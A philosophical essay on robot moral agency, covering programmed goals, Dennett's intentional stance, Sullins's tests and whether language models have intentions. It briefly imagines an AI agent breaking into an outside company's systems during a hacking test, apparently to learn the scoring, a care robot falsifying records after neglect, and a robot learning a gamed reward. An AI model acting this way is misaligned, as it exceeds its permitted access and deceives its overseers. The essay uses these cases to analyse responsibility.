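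### Does it matter how a robot got its character?

Many arguments against robot agency claim that robots lack some capacity, such as feeling or self-reflection. Hakli and Mäkelä thought this a good strategy in general, but noticed that roboticists can always promise to build the missing capacity into the next model. They therefore imagined that engineers had built a robot with consciousness, emotions and beliefs about its own beliefs, which could examine its values and adopt those best supported by reasons. They argued that even this robot might not be responsible for its actions, because of how it acquired its capacities.

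They relied on the philosopher Alfred Mele, who holds that whether someone is autonomous depends partly on her past. In his example, Ann is a philosopher who enjoys her work and does it twelve hours a day, seven days a week. Her colleague Beth is equally talented but, after years of careful reflection, values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. He fails to persuade her, so he hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann and brainwashers to replace Beth's values with Ann's. Beth now works just as hard, enjoys it and approves of her new life whenever she thinks it over. The two women's present psychology seems alike in every way that matters, yet Mele judges that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not. If he is right, the difference must lie in their histories.

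Mele explained the difference in terms of pro-attitudes, which are favourable attitudes such as values and preferences. Someone has a pro-attitude authentically only if she was not compelled to have it, except by her own arrangement. An attitude counts as compelled only if she cannot shed it, meaning that her psychology prevents her from creating conditions under which she could get rid of or greatly weaken it.

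Beth had values of her own for the brainwashers to override, and a newly built robot has none. Mele had a case for this too. He imagined a devil who creates an agent complete with values that she cannot shed, and he held that these would also count as compelled. Hakli and Mäkelä applied the idea to robots. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A robot needs some goal in order to do anything at all, including learn.
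2. Other people program at least one such goal into it, and it cannot shed that goal.
3. So the goal counts as compelled, and the robot does not have it authentically.
4. An agent's responsibility is undermined when its actions are rooted in a goal that it does not have authentically.
5. So the robot's responsibility for the actions that flow from its programmed goal is undermined.

They did not think that learning would help. In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, but it needs a reward function, a rule that sets the reward for each result. The designers supply that function, and it guides what the machine learns.

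Compatibilists disagree about whether agents who were designed or manipulated by others can be morally responsible. *Artificial Moral Agency* (Gudmunsen, 2023) reviews their replies at length. Harry Frankfurt held that responsibility depends on what sort of person someone is, whatever made her that way, and he saw no paradox in a manipulator creating a morally free agent. Gary Watson found it hard to see what difference it could make whether nature or a designer determined someone's actions. On this view, even the brainwashed Beth is responsible, which many people find hard to believe.

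John Martin Fischer took a middle position that is more promising for robots. On his view, an adult whose mind has been manipulated may decide by a process that is not her own, and then she is not responsible for her decisions. But designers who equip an agent from the beginning override nothing, so its decision process can still be its own. Mele is an awkward source of support for Hakli and Mäkelä. In a later example of his, a nearly omniscient being called Diana assembles a zygote so that the man who develops from it, Ernie, will perform a certain action thirty years later. Mele suggested that compatibilists should regard Ernie as free and responsible, because in a deterministic universe his origin does not differ significantly from anyone else's.

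Hakli and Mäkelä also weakened their case by accepting that compulsion need not come from an agent. Evolution has made us crave sugar and salt, and most parents could not stop caring about their children if they tried. We did not arrange to have these attitudes. If they count as compelled, then a mother who steals food for her child is not fully responsible, and the argument applies to people as well as robots, just as Bringsjord's did. Hakli and Mäkelä said that the kind of determination matters, and that engineering a robot's values is closer to brainwashing than to an ordinary upbringing. But if they accept that a mindless process can compel someone, they need to explain why evolution does not.

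Gudmunsen tried to supply the missing difference. He started from Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias's proposal that the causal source of an action is, roughly, the factor that most reliably makes a difference to whether the action happens across a range of circumstances. If you walk home from work, the causal source is usually your decision, since you would have stayed if you had decided to stay. Under Gudmunsen's condition, you do not act autonomously, and cannot be responsible for what you do, if the causal source of your action is another agent's action. Brainwashers and designers are agents, but evolution is not, so the desires we inherited from it do not take away our autonomy.

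Gudmunsen's view gives critics a good reply to Sullins's comparison between programmers and parents. Parents decide to conceive a child, but they leave the child's genes to random and evolutionary processes, so their decision is not the causal source of what the child later does. Designers determine far more about what they make, and they adjust their choices to circumstances to get the result they want. For example, someone designing a golf ball for use on the moon would choose a heavier material to make up for the weaker gravity. Gudmunsen concluded that designers are normally the causal source of what their machines do, and that they are for all existing artificial systems, including those that learn.

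This is half of a larger difficulty he found for artificial moral agents. A moral agent must also respond adequately to moral reasons, and he argued that artificial agents normally cannot both do this and be autonomous. A machine might respond to moral reasons by deferring to someone else's moral judgement, but then the source of its moral actions would lie outside it. He proposed that artificial agents might instead evolve, as we did, in an environment whose designers took care not to determine how the agents turned out. Such agents could be both autonomous and responsive to moral reasons.

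Fischer objects to views of this kind because he finds it unclear why an agent's involvement at the start should matter if everything afterwards is the same. Suppose Beth gets Ann's values by passing through a strange electrical field, with no dean or brainwashers involved. Gudmunsen accepts that she would then meet his historical condition for autonomy. This is hard to believe, because the field has done exactly what the brainwashers did and Beth had no more say in it.

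It is also doubtful that designers are always the causal source of actions they tried to prevent. Suppose a care robot learns to ignore a patient who complains a lot. Its designers would have stopped this if they had known, so the neglect does not follow from their plans the way the golf ball's weight does. Gudmunsen does not require that a designer intend the action, so the design might still be the most reliable cause of the neglect. But someone would have to show this for the particular case, and we are most likely to ask whether a robot is responsible when it does something nobody wanted.

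### What machine learning changes

When engineers train a system on examples or rewards, they often cannot predict what it will do. In that sense, a trained system is more independent of its makers than PERI was. But people still choose what to train it for, which is why neither Hew nor Hakli and Mäkelä thought that learning could make a machine responsible.

A machine may still end up pursuing a different goal from the one people chose for its training. Suppose engineers reward a care robot whenever a patient reports that she is content. The robot might learn to ask only cheerful patients. Nobody chose that goal, so in one sense the robot has become independent of its programmers' choice. But the goal arose by accident in training, without the robot choosing it, and seems no more the robot's own than a decision by PERI's random factor would be.

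Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, give a fuller account of what current systems lack by distinguishing basic, autonomous and moral agency. A basic agent pursues goals by adapting to its surroundings, as a bacterium does when it moves towards food. An autonomous agent also sets its own goals, has a real choice among worthwhile options, and can reflect on and revise its values. Formosa et al. use "moral agent" in the usual sense.

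Formosa and colleagues place current AI systems near the bottom of this scale. A self-driving car has what they call machine autonomy because, unlike a remote-controlled toy, it can follow a complex algorithm without real-time human input. But they argue that such systems lack even the basic agency of a bacterium, because the systems only optimise objectives that people specified beforehand. The systems' values, if they have any, come from training data and human feedback. Formosa and colleagues compare them to people who grew up under severe oppression and absorbed their oppressors' values, except that the systems also cannot question what they have absorbed.

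The comparison with oppression gives little reason to deny robots moral agency. We may think a man from a violently racist family is less autonomous than he should be, but we still expect him not to attack his neighbours. The same is true of the requirement of worthwhile options. Formosa and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which a man stuck in a pit can choose only whether to drink a drop of water now or later. He hardly directs his own life, but if someone else fell into the pit, he could still wrong her by stealing her share of the water. A moral agent does not seem to need full autonomy, and Formosa and colleagues themselves leave open the possibility that a future system could have limited moral agency without being conscious.

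Their point about reflection is harder to answer. Frankfurt thought that an agent must be able to form desires about its own desires, and many other compatibilists require something similar. So a compatibilist could reject every argument from programming and manufacture and still deny that current systems are autonomous, because they cannot reconsider their values. But she would need evidence about what the systems can do as well as where they came from.

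Some of that evidence may be out of date. Formosa and colleagues describe language models as fundamentally reactive, unable to learn from experience as it happens or to adapt to new contexts. This fits a chatbot that answers one message at a time better than it fits an AI agent that works through a long task, notices that its plan has failed and tries another. Such an agent is more independent of live control, and its developers can probably foresee less of what it will do. But it might spend a week on a job without ever asking whether the job was worth doing, so we can infer little about its goals from how long it can work.

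An agent that set its task aside for moral reasons would be stronger evidence of independence. In *Moral Rebel Agents*, Muñoz-Avila and Aha (2026) built four agents that can do this and compared them with one that pursues its assigned task regardless of morality. A utilitarian agent looks for the best outcomes, a deontic agent enforces norms, a third agent combines the two approaches, and a "dutiful" agent also tries to preserve its commitment to the task. The agents made different trade-offs between carrying out rescues, finishing their tasks and complying with norms. The combined and dutiful agents behaved quite differently, even though they drew on the same moral theories.

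These rebels are somewhat independent of the goals a user gives them. They are much less independent of the researchers, who built in the kinds of moral consideration that could justify a rebellion. By Hew's criterion, the rebels would be no closer to moral agency than the obedient agent, since their rules for disobeying also came from people.

An agent that gave up a goal its developers had trained into it, and could explain why, would be more like the mercenary who became a peace activist. Its developers might struggle to tell this change of heart from a malfunction, though, and they would have reason to guard against both. According to *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, capable agents without moral autonomy are a greater risk because they are less likely to arrive at moral behaviour by themselves. But an agent that could choose its own goals might still choose bad ones, as people do.

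## What does it mean to explain a robot's behaviour by its intentions?

People who argue about where a robot's goals came from usually assume that it has some. So does anyone who says that a robot meant to hurt a patient. A robot passes the intention test if observers can make sense of its behaviour only by crediting it with a purpose to do good or harm. But we often talk about machines this way without meaning it literally. Someone whose printer keeps jamming may say that it hates them. To apply the test, we need to know when such talk is more than a figure of speech. Daniel Dennett gave the best-known answer, which he introduced with the example of a chess computer.

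### One chess computer, predicted in three ways

Suppose you are playing chess against a computer and want to predict its next move. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) described three strategies you might use, which he called stances.

From the physical stance, you predict what a machine will do from the laws of nature and the present state of its parts. To predict a chess computer's reply, you would trace the electrical effects of your move through every circuit. Dennett thought that this would work in principle but would be hopeless in practice, because far too many parts affect the result. People mostly take the physical stance when something has broken. For example, you can predict that a computer full of flood water will not answer your opening move, even if you know nothing about chess.

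From the design stance, you predict what a machine will do from how it is meant to work, ignoring its materials. With a copy of the program and enough patience, you could follow its instructions by hand and arrive at the same move as the machine. You can take this stance at several levels of detail, treating the machine as a set of parts that generate strategies and test their consequences, or as transistors and switches. You assume that each part does its job, so a loose wire could make your prediction wrong.

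By 1971 the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict like this. An opponent's best hope was to work out the most rational move and expect the computer to make it. This is called the intentional stance. You attribute to the machine a goal, such as checkmate, and some information, such as the rules and the positions of the pieces, and work out what a rational player with both would do. If you have left your queen where a bishop can take it without being recaptured, you expect the computer to take it.

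These predictions can fail in their own ways. There may be no single best move, you may be too weak a player to find it, or the program may have a flaw that makes it blunder. Your prediction may also depend on what you think the computer knows about you, for example that you cannot see four moves ahead. Dennett took it as a tribute to the programmers that such precarious predictions came true often enough to be useful.

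One person can use all three stances without contradiction. You would take the intentional stance to play against the computer, the design stance to redesign it, and the physical stance to repair it.

The intentional stance is named after intentionality in the sense of being about something, which Dennett wrote with a capital letter to distinguish it from the narrower notion of intending to do something. But intentions are among the states one can attribute from this stance, along with beliefs, hopes and fears, so his theory bears on Sullins's test.

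### What a belief is, on this view

In 1971 Dennett defined an intentional system as anything whose behaviour people can at least sometimes explain and predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it. The definition does not require that it really have them, and he thought it was misplaced to ask whether a chess computer really believes that your queen is undefended. You can call what the computer has beliefs, "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots", and you will predict the same moves. He added that something is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it. The choice of strategy is practical, and an opponent who is willing to lose could refuse to take the intentional stance, which means treating the computer as if it had beliefs and desires.

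In a later essay, "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett resisted the conclusion that this makes belief a convenient fiction, like the average family with 1.8 children. He argued that a pattern exists in data if there is a way to describe the data more briefly than by listing every item, whether or not anyone has found it. When we attribute beliefs and desires, we pick out patterns of this kind in behaviour. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, explains that Dennett did not deny that we could take the physical or design stance towards people. He held that we would miss real patterns if we took only those.

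In 1971, Dennett used the example of a mouse to argue against the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who hoped to predict behaviour without mentioning beliefs or desires. Suppose a mouse has learned to get food by taking exactly four steps forward and pressing a bar with its nose, and an experimenter then moves the bar an inch further away. Someone who had recorded only the mouse's bodily movements would expect it to take four steps and miss the bar, but someone who thinks that the mouse wants food, and that it believes pressing the bar will bring it, would expect a fifth step.

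We also have to attribute beliefs and desires in sets. A man who stands under a tree may believe it is raining, but we can infer this only if we assume he wants to stay dry. If he wants to get wet, he may have chosen the tree because he believes it drips. No single action reveals a belief or a desire, so we have to assume the man is fairly rational and look for a combination that fits most of what he does.

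As Semler notes, Dennett held that even thermostats have beliefs about the world. A thermostat might believe that the room is too cold. In "True Believers" (1981), he replied to the worry that everything would then have beliefs by arguing that we could say a lectern wants to stay where it is and believes it is already there, but this would not help us predict anything we could not already predict. A thermostat at least responds to its surroundings, and Dennett saw no sharp boundary between it and systems with many more beliefs and richer connections to the world.

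Attributing "beliefs" to the thermostat probably does not help us much either. Once we know that it turns the boiler on below eighteen degrees, which is easy to learn, it is hard to see what we gain by adding that it believes the room is cold. Still, Dennett did not think that having beliefs in this thin sense made anything responsible for what it did, so his willingness to attribute them to thermostats matters less for robot ethics than one might expect.

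### Is the explanation useful or unavoidable?

Sullins's intention test closely resembles Dennett's intentional stance but is not a direct application of it. Sullins did not mention the stance in his 2006 passage on intention, and the only work by Dennett in his reference list is the essay about HAL, the computer that kills astronauts in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He left the passage unchanged when he revised the article.

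Sullins also set a stricter standard than Dennett, who recommended the intentional stance wherever it predicts well. Sullins wrote in his abstract that we must be able to explain the robot's behaviour "only by ascribing" an intention, and in the body of the article that the behaviour must leave us "forced to rely" on ideas such as intention. Dennett allowed that a thermostat has beliefs, but it would fail Sullins's standard because we can explain why it turns the boiler on without mentioning them.

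The two standards nearly coincide for a chess computer. Dennett observed that the intentional stance worked for the best chess programs when no other sort of prediction was manageable, and he called it "pragmatically necessary" in such cases. But a chess computer would still fail Sullins's intention test, because he also required the intention to be one of doing good or harm, not just winning at chess.

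Dennett was stricter than Sullins in one respect, because he expected the intentional stance to yield predictions, which can turn out to be false. Sullins wrote about making sense of behaviour, which people can do afterwards with little risk of being wrong. Suppose a woman finds her mother's alarm button under the bed and decides that the care robot hid it out of spite. If she is right, she should have some idea of when the robot will do it again and what it will do if she ties the button to the bed rail. If she has no idea, her explanation only makes sense of what the robot has already done.

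She also faces the problem of the man under the tree. The robot may want to hurt her mother and know what the button is for, or it may want to protect her mother and wrongly believe that the cord might strangle her. Both explanations fit what the robot has done so far, and both attribute an intention to it, one cruel and the other kind. Even if we have to conclude from its behaviour that the robot has some intention, we may need many more observations to tell which. Sullins could have dealt with both problems by requiring successful predictions as well as explanations.

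### What else Dennett required of a moral agent

Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, describes Dennett's view that being an intentional system, something that can be treated as a rational believer, is necessary for moral agency but not sufficient. Spiegel compares artificial agents to infants and complex animals, which people regard as having intentions but not as morally responsible.

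Dennett also required higher-order intentionality, which means having beliefs or desires about beliefs or desires. A robot nurse has a first-order belief if it believes that a patient is asleep, a second-order belief if it believes that she believes she is alone, and a third-order desire if it wants her to recognise that it wants her to stay in bed. Higher-order attitudes can also be about one's own mind, as when a smoker wants not to want cigarettes.

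For this requirement, Dennett cited a work of his from 1976, the year he published "Conditions of Personhood", which gives a theory of what it takes to be a person in the moral sense. Wilson (1984), in *Functionalism and Moral Personhood*, reduces the theory to four conditions. A person must be an intentional system, be capable of reciprocity, be able to communicate, and be conscious or self-conscious. Reciprocity requires second-order attitudes, because it involves beliefs about what others believe. Communication requires third-order attitudes, because a speaker intends her listener to recognise what she intends. Consciousness, on this account, involves desires about one's own desires. Dennett was reluctant to say that the four conditions were enough, but Wilson thought he treated them as enough for practical purposes.

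One way to tell whether a machine has higher-order attitudes is to attribute only the simplest beliefs and desires that will account for its behaviour. Wilson reports that Dennett recommended this, following a rule from the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan. A dog that scratches at the door, for example, may want its owner to understand that it wants to go out, or it may only want the door to open and have learned that scratching works. We should attribute the simpler desire unless the dog does something that this desire cannot explain. Dennett's standard for higher-order attitudes was therefore close to Sullins's, since both wanted us to attribute them only when we had to.

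Dennett applied these ideas to machines in the HAL essay, which he drafted in February 1996 and published in 1997. In English and American law, murder requires *mens rea*, or a guilty mind. On the definition Dennett used, this can be a purpose, a belief or mere negligence, and the killer need not feel anything. He thought many computer programs already had purposes and beliefs, and his main example was IBM's Deep Blue, which had just beaten the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in the first game of a match.

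Dennett argued that Deep Blue deserved the credit for that game. While Kasparov was fiercely attacking its king, Deep Blue captured a stray pawn, which none of the grandmasters watching would have dared to do. Its designers did not find the winning moves. We may congratulate them, but we may also congratulate Kasparov's teachers and parents, and he still deserves the credit for going on to win the match. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a program's achievements always belong to its programmers.

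Yet Deep Blue was not morally responsible for anything, partly because it could not do wrong. It could not even consider cheating, and chess gave it no other opportunity for a misdeed. A human grandmaster might lose on purpose to save a life or keep a promise, and we might blame one who refused. Deep Blue would have needed far more information about the world outside chess to face such choices. It also lacked responsibility because it could barely monitor itself. It avoided searching the same line of play twice, but only because its designers had programmed it to. It could not discuss its own style of play, or criticise and change the settings that controlled its search.

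HAL would be a better candidate. He remarks that he has never seen anything quite like this before, and he reports a suspicion that he cannot get rid of. Dennett took these remarks as signs that HAL has beliefs about his own thoughts.

HAL would need more than self-monitoring to be responsible. Dennett considered whether HAL's training had brainwashed him, which would reduce his responsibility. He proposed that an agent can still think for itself if it is open to reasons, meaning that new evidence and rational persuasion can change its mind. HAL would also need to know enough about the world to understand a little of human life. Dennett required only a little because we blame many people who cannot imagine what it is like to be anyone else.

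He expected that a machine would have to acquire this knowledge by living in a body among people, as MIT engineers hoped their humanoid robot Cog would. But he thought this was only a practical requirement, and that a machine would have the same abilities and deserve the same moral standing if programmers could write in the same knowledge and a set of false childhood memories. Hakli and Mäkelä would disagree, because they think a robot's history can undermine its responsibility even if it has all the right abilities.

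Sullins fairly summarised the HAL essay as arguing that a machine like HAL could count as a murderer, but Dennett did not conclude that HAL was guilty. He considered several excuses, including insanity and duress, and sketched a defence based on the astronauts' plan to disconnect HAL, which HAL may have believed would endanger the whole mission. Nobody would construct such a defence for the robotic arm that killed the repairman in Akashi, because excuses are relevant only for something that, like HAL, might be guilty.

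Sullins's intention test includes none of these extra requirements. A robot that hid a patient's alarm button because it wanted her to suffer would pass the test, even if it had no beliefs about what she thinks and could not ask itself whether it should stop. On Dennett's view, it would be no more responsible than a vicious dog. Dennett seems right. When a man hits someone without thinking, we blame him partly because he could have thought. If nothing in the robot could have restrained its desire, we should switch it off, but there would be little point in reproaching it.

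### The trouble with being "forced"

The intention test seems to rank some robots the wrong way round. Suppose one care robot has a very short program that makes it put any small object within reach in a drawer when the light in a room fades. Every evening the patient's alarm button disappears just as she is about to need it, and her family, who know nothing about the program, can think of no explanation except malice. Another robot weighs dozens of considerations about each patient, but its engineers can trace every decision through the code. The simple robot seems to pass the test because its observers have no other explanation for its behaviour, while the sophisticated one seems to fail because its observers do.

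The example shows that the result of the test can depend on how much the observer knows. Semler discusses a general version of this idea, called "strong interpretivism", which holds that something has mental states if and only if we need the intentional stance to explain its behaviour. However, we can usually explain a robot's behaviour by its programming instead, and could in principle explain people's behaviour by their neurons. If having another explanation ruled out mental states, we would not have any either. The philosophers Millière and Buckner call inferring the absence of mental states in this way the redescription fallacy. It is like arguing that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is only hammers striking strings.

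Strong interpretivism also implies that mental states can disappear as knowledge grows. Ancient peoples explained natural events by the intentions of the gods or of the forces themselves, which nobody needs to do now that we understand the weather. We conclude that the wind never had intentions, not that it lost them when meteorology improved. Semler also has a practical worry that if being hard to understand makes a machine more likely to count as having a mind, companies may have an incentive to build machines that nobody understands.

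Dennett himself wanted psychologists to rely less on the intentional stance over time. If you explain a chess move by saying that the computer wanted to win, you take its rationality for granted. Dennett compared this to borrowing intelligence, and thought that scientists must eventually repay the loan by showing how the system's design produces the rational behaviour. If beliefs are real patterns, they would survive such an explanation, because explaining a pattern does not make it go away. The threat is greater for intentions as Sullins tests for them, because if psychologists could ever explain all rational behaviour this way, nothing would force them to mention anyone's intentions.

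Wilson had already made a similar objection to Dennett's theory of persons. If being a person depends on how others find it useful to explain you, your moral standing will vary with their goals and skill. A robber who only wants to tie you up can treat you as a physical object. Wilson also imagined designing a learning computer so sophisticated that he had to treat it as a communicating agent, while it could predict him entirely from the design stance. He would have to grant the computer rights while accepting that it was entitled to deny his. Wilson concluded that the choice of stance reveals more about the person choosing than about what she is trying to explain.

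Dennett can use "Real Patterns" to answer part of this, since the robber's victim has the same beliefs whether or not the robber is interested in them. Sullins cannot give the same answer without changing his test, because whether someone is forced to use an explanation depends on what other explanations she has.

Sullins could instead appeal to levels of abstraction, since he required intentions only "at the level of the interaction between the agents involved". The engineers who explain the sophisticated robot line by line are working at a different level, so their explanation does not stop the robot from meeting his requirement.

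This reply works for the sophisticated robot but seems to worsen the problem with the simple one, because the patient's family are already observing it at the right level. However, they can attend to the right features without observing them thoroughly. If they watched for another week, they might notice that the robot also puts away teaspoons, and that it never touches the button while the lamp is on. They could then predict its behaviour better by supposing that it tidies small objects in the dark than by supposing that it is malicious, and they would not need to see the program.

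So Sullins could say that we must attribute an intention to a robot only if no simpler account of its behaviour at that level would predict the behaviour equally well in a wide range of situations. Lederman and Mahowald, whom Semler quotes, similarly define a hypothesis as explaining behaviour well if it is simple enough compared with the alternatives and predicts accurately enough what would happen in many different circumstances.

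With this change, a robot could no longer pass just because its observers were ignorant, and the test would be much closer to Dennett's. A machine would still pass if its behaviour fitted an intention in every situation but came from a crude internal process, like the machine in Ned Block's argument that behaviour cannot prove intelligence. Sullins would probably accept this, since he did not require the intention to be real.

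### Do existing AI systems have intentions?

Semler argues that existing AI systems have no mental states even by a more lenient standard, "moderate interpretivism". On this view, something has mental states if and only if the intentional stance is useful for explaining its behaviour. Semler applies the standard to language models and to AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself.

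A language model learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a text. Semler thinks this training usually explains what the model writes better than any beliefs do. One reason is that its apparent beliefs are unstable. Users can get a completely different answer by slightly rewording a question, and can easily persuade a chatbot to ignore its apparent scruples.

Semler illustrates the point with Shanahan and colleagues' comparison of how a person and a chatbot play twenty questions. The person thinks of an object and answers questions about it. The chatbot's answers may be just as consistent, but if you ask it to reveal the object several times from the same point in the game, it may name a different one each time, which suggests that it never had a particular object in mind.

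Semler also cites experiments by McCoy and colleagues, who found that language models were better at a simple letter-shifting cipher when the resulting message was a common phrase than when it was an unusual sentence. The models were also better at putting words in alphabetical order than in reverse alphabetical order. These results are hard to explain by the models' beliefs about ciphers or the alphabet, but easy to explain by their having learned from the statistics of text.

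Lederman and Mahowald defend the opposite view about at least one kind of behaviour. When ChatGPT had to invent a new name for a historical figure and give facts about that person, it described a "Marion Starlight" whose life matched Robespierre's. They argue that if language models can introduce new names like this, the best explanation is that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre. Attributing this intention to the model would also let us predict its answers to further questions. Semler replies that the name may have been in the training data, and that a system predicting likely text would keep using it for Robespierre anyway. Semler adds that one impressive ability would not justify attributing intentions to a system if they did not help explain the rest of its behaviour.

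The appeal to likely text is less convincing than it sounds, because knowing that ChatGPT will write something likely does little to help you predict what it will write about Marion Starlight's death. To predict a guillotine, you need to know that the name stands for Robespierre.

Semler's argument about AlphaZero has a similar weakness. In 2009 Dennett still held that the best way to predict chess computers was to treat them as rational players who want to win. Semler answers that AlphaZero's training explains its moves just as well, and sometimes better. If the rules of chess changed, AlphaZero would keep playing by the old ones, however many games it lost, whereas a human player would learn the new ones. That is a good prediction from the design stance. But you cannot predict where AlphaZero will move its bishop next just from knowing how it learned. You have to work out which move is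 best, as Dennett recommended in 1971. And an inability to learn does not show that something has no beliefs, since some people with brain injuries cannot form new memories but keep many of their old beliefs.

Instability is a stronger objection, since explaining a system by its beliefs is not useful if they change with every question. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each conversation with a language model may produce a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Semler finds it implausible that a prompt could turn a non-agent into an agent. But most of the evidence in the thesis concerns chatbots from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since built agents that pursue a single task through many steps. It would be worth testing how stable these agents' goals are.

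Suppose such an agent broke into an unrelated company's computers during a test of its hacking abilities. Investigators might decide the best explanation was that it wanted to find out how the test was scored.

Even if they were right, it is unclear whether the agent would pass the intention test, because a desire to understand a scoring system is not a desire to do good or harm. But much human wrongdoing isn't motivated by a desire to do good or harm either. We blame a factory owner who poisons a river to save money, even though he does not want the fish to die. The definition of *mens rea* that Dennett used would cover him, since it includes belief and negligence as well as purpose.

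Sullins's looser wording requires only that harmful actions seem deliberate and calculated. It copes better with cases in which a robot does harm without wanting to, such as a robot nurse that leaves a patient on the floor to finish its round on time. The robot would not have meant to hurt the patient, but a human nurse who did the same would have failed in her duty.

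## What would show that a robot grasps a responsibility?

A nurse who leaves a patient on the floor fails in a duty of her job. She may also have caused his injuries, her hospital may have to pay for them, and his family may blame her. Someone is "responsible" in a different sense in each case, and a robot might be responsible in one sense but not the others.

### Four senses of "responsible"

Suppose a pump on a hospital ward gives a patient ten times the right dose of morphine during the night. The pump is causally responsible for the overdose, just as a loose roof tile can be responsible for a head injury. The night nurse has role responsibility for the patient, which means the duties that come with a position. Hers include checking his breathing every hour, and she does so. The hospital is legally liable, because a court orders it to compensate him even though its managers did nothing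 wrong. The technician who signed the pump's safety certificate without testing it is accountable, because he is the person it is fitting to blame.

Real cases are rarely this simple. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an operator of the Therac-25 radiation machine who came to ignore its frequent, cryptic error messages because most had nothing to do with safety. She then failed to notice that the machine was set to overdose a patient. She helped cause the harm and had a duty to watch for it, but it is much less clear how much blame she deserves.

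If a hospital replaced its night nurse with a robot, the responsibility test could give us evidence that the robot treats itself as having a nurse's duties. The test would not establish who was liable for the robot's mistakes. Legislatures and courts decide that, and they could make the owner pay whatever the robot understood. Nor do we need the test to find out what the robot caused. Sullins hoped to move from evidence that a robot accepts its duties to accountability, but someone can accept a duty without being fully accountable for it. A seven-year-old who is looking after the class hamster may take her duty very seriously, but if the hamster starves, we will still mostly blame the teacher.

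### How could a program believe in a duty?

Sullins wrote that the robot's belief in its duty may be "merely apparent", so long as it is "motivational in solving moral questions". He did not explain what such a state would be.

A robot's belief that patients come first has to affect what it does when there are reasons for each of its options. Storing the sentence "patients come first" in its memory would not be enough if no other part of the program used it. The program might, for example, score every possible action and penalize leaving a call for help unanswered more than delivering laundry late. It might instead have a rule that excludes some actions before it compares the rest. A trained neural network might have no single number or rule that represents the belief, and engineers would have to infer it from a consistent tendency in the robot's behavior.

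All of these states would move the robot, but they might be no more than preferences. A delivery robot could have a penalty for dropping parcels, and we would not say that it believed it had a duty to them. A belief in a duty probably differs from a preference in what else it does. A man who promised to bring his friend coffee and forgot still owes her something, but he would have nothing to put right if he had merely wanted coffee and got tea. He also cannot cancel the promise, as he could a preference, just by deciding that he would rather stay at home. A robot's state would be more like a belief in a duty if it worked in these ways, tying the robot to a particular person and leaving it with something to do when it had failed her.

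### From filling a role to grasping it

Sullins argued that because a human nurse is a moral agent, a machine that carried out the same duties would be one too if it met his other requirements. But taking over the work shows very little by itself about whether a machine grasps a responsibility. Lift attendants used to close the doors safely and turn people away when the car was full. A modern lift weighs its load, stays where it is if there are too many passengers, and reopens its doors when somebody's arm is in the way. Passengers' lives depend on the lift, but the attendant's duties passed to the people who make and inspect it, not to the lift itself.

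So the argument depends on Sullins's condition that we can make sense of the robot's behaviour *only* by assuming that it has a responsibility. A robot that puts its duty before an instruction does not necessarily meet this condition, because the lift does something similar. When overloaded, it stays still even if a passenger keeps pressing the button, and its weight sensor is enough to explain this. As with intentions, a fairer test is whether a simpler account would predict the behaviour equally well.

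Suppose a manager tells a care robot to finish its round by ten, and it stops to help a man who has fallen. A rule to stop for anyone on the floor would explain this, but it would explain much less if the robot also called a colleague when its lifting arm was broken, stayed to talk when the man was frightened but unhurt, and carried on when it found he had only lain down to do back exercises. What the man needed from a nurse would explain all these responses. A robot that grasped the nurse's role would also have to hold back at times, because patients are entitled to refuse their medicine and some decisions belong to the doctor.

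We could also ask the robot for its reasons. Stahl (2006), in *Responsible computers?*, traced "responsibility" to "response" and described it as a duty to answer to somebody for something. The robot's answers would be better evidence if they fitted what it did next. If it told us it had skipped a patient's wash because she was asleep, it should wash her once she was awake, and reconsider if she said she would rather be woken. Without such consistent behaviour, a fluent justification proves little, because language models learn from vast amounts of text in which people justify themselves.

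The strongest evidence might come from how the robot behaves after a failure. It could correct an error by changing the next day's schedule, but to make amends it would have to do something for the person it had let down. If it forgot to take a woman to the day room to meet her brother, it might admit this to her, telephone him and arrange another visit. An engineer could write a routine for that too, so we would want to see whether the robot matched its amends to what each patient had lost.

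Bad behaviour can also be evidence. Suppose the robot leaves the man on the floor and then alters its records to show that it found him in bed. This is hard to explain unless the robot registers that it was supposed to help him. But it did not act on that duty, so by Sullins's wording its belief does not seem to have been motivational, and the robot would fail the test. This is awkward because the people we blame most are often those who knew their duty and ignored it. Sullins could avoid the problem by requiring only that the duty be able to motivate the robot, which the robot might show by helping on other nights.

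### Patients who cannot demand an answer

Read literally, Sullins's phrase about a responsibility "to some other moral agent(s)" has an implication he probably did not intend. A robot could stop being a moral agent when a hospital moved it from a surgical ward to a dementia ward, even if it cared for everyone in the same way, because patients with advanced dementia may not be moral agents. A nurse who leaves a woman with advanced dementia in wet sheets wrongs the woman herself, even if she has no family. This is a problem for the reply that the robot's duty on the dementia ward is to the patients' families or to the hospital.

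The phrase may confuse the person to whom a nurse has a duty with the person who can demand an explanation when the nurse neglects it. Most patients are both. Stahl thought that whoever answers must at least be able to understand whoever asks, but a woman with advanced dementia may be unable to ask, in which case her daughter or the ward sister has to ask for her. The responsibility test would be better worded so that the robot's duty is to some moral patient. Other moral agents would then be involved when someone had to call the robot to account.

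### What would it mean to hold a robot to account?

Hakli and Mäkelä (2019) argued in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* that it is hard to understand what holding a robot responsible could mean in practice. They were replying to philosophers, such as Sullins, who suggest that the machine itself could be responsible because no one else seems to be. They explained that machines that learn open up the responsibility gap Matthias described, and that treating the people involved as a group does not close it, because the group also lacks the necessary knowledge and control.

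Hakli and Mäkelä also rejected a compromise in which people and machines form a "hybrid" agent and the machine bears part of the responsibility. They concluded from the way engineers manufacture robots that robots cannot be moral agents at all. If they are right, robots cannot be even partly responsible. Sullins thought of robots as fellow members of a moral community and of their programmers as only somewhat responsible for what the robots do, but on Hakli and Mäkelä's view the rest of the responsibility cannot go to the robot.

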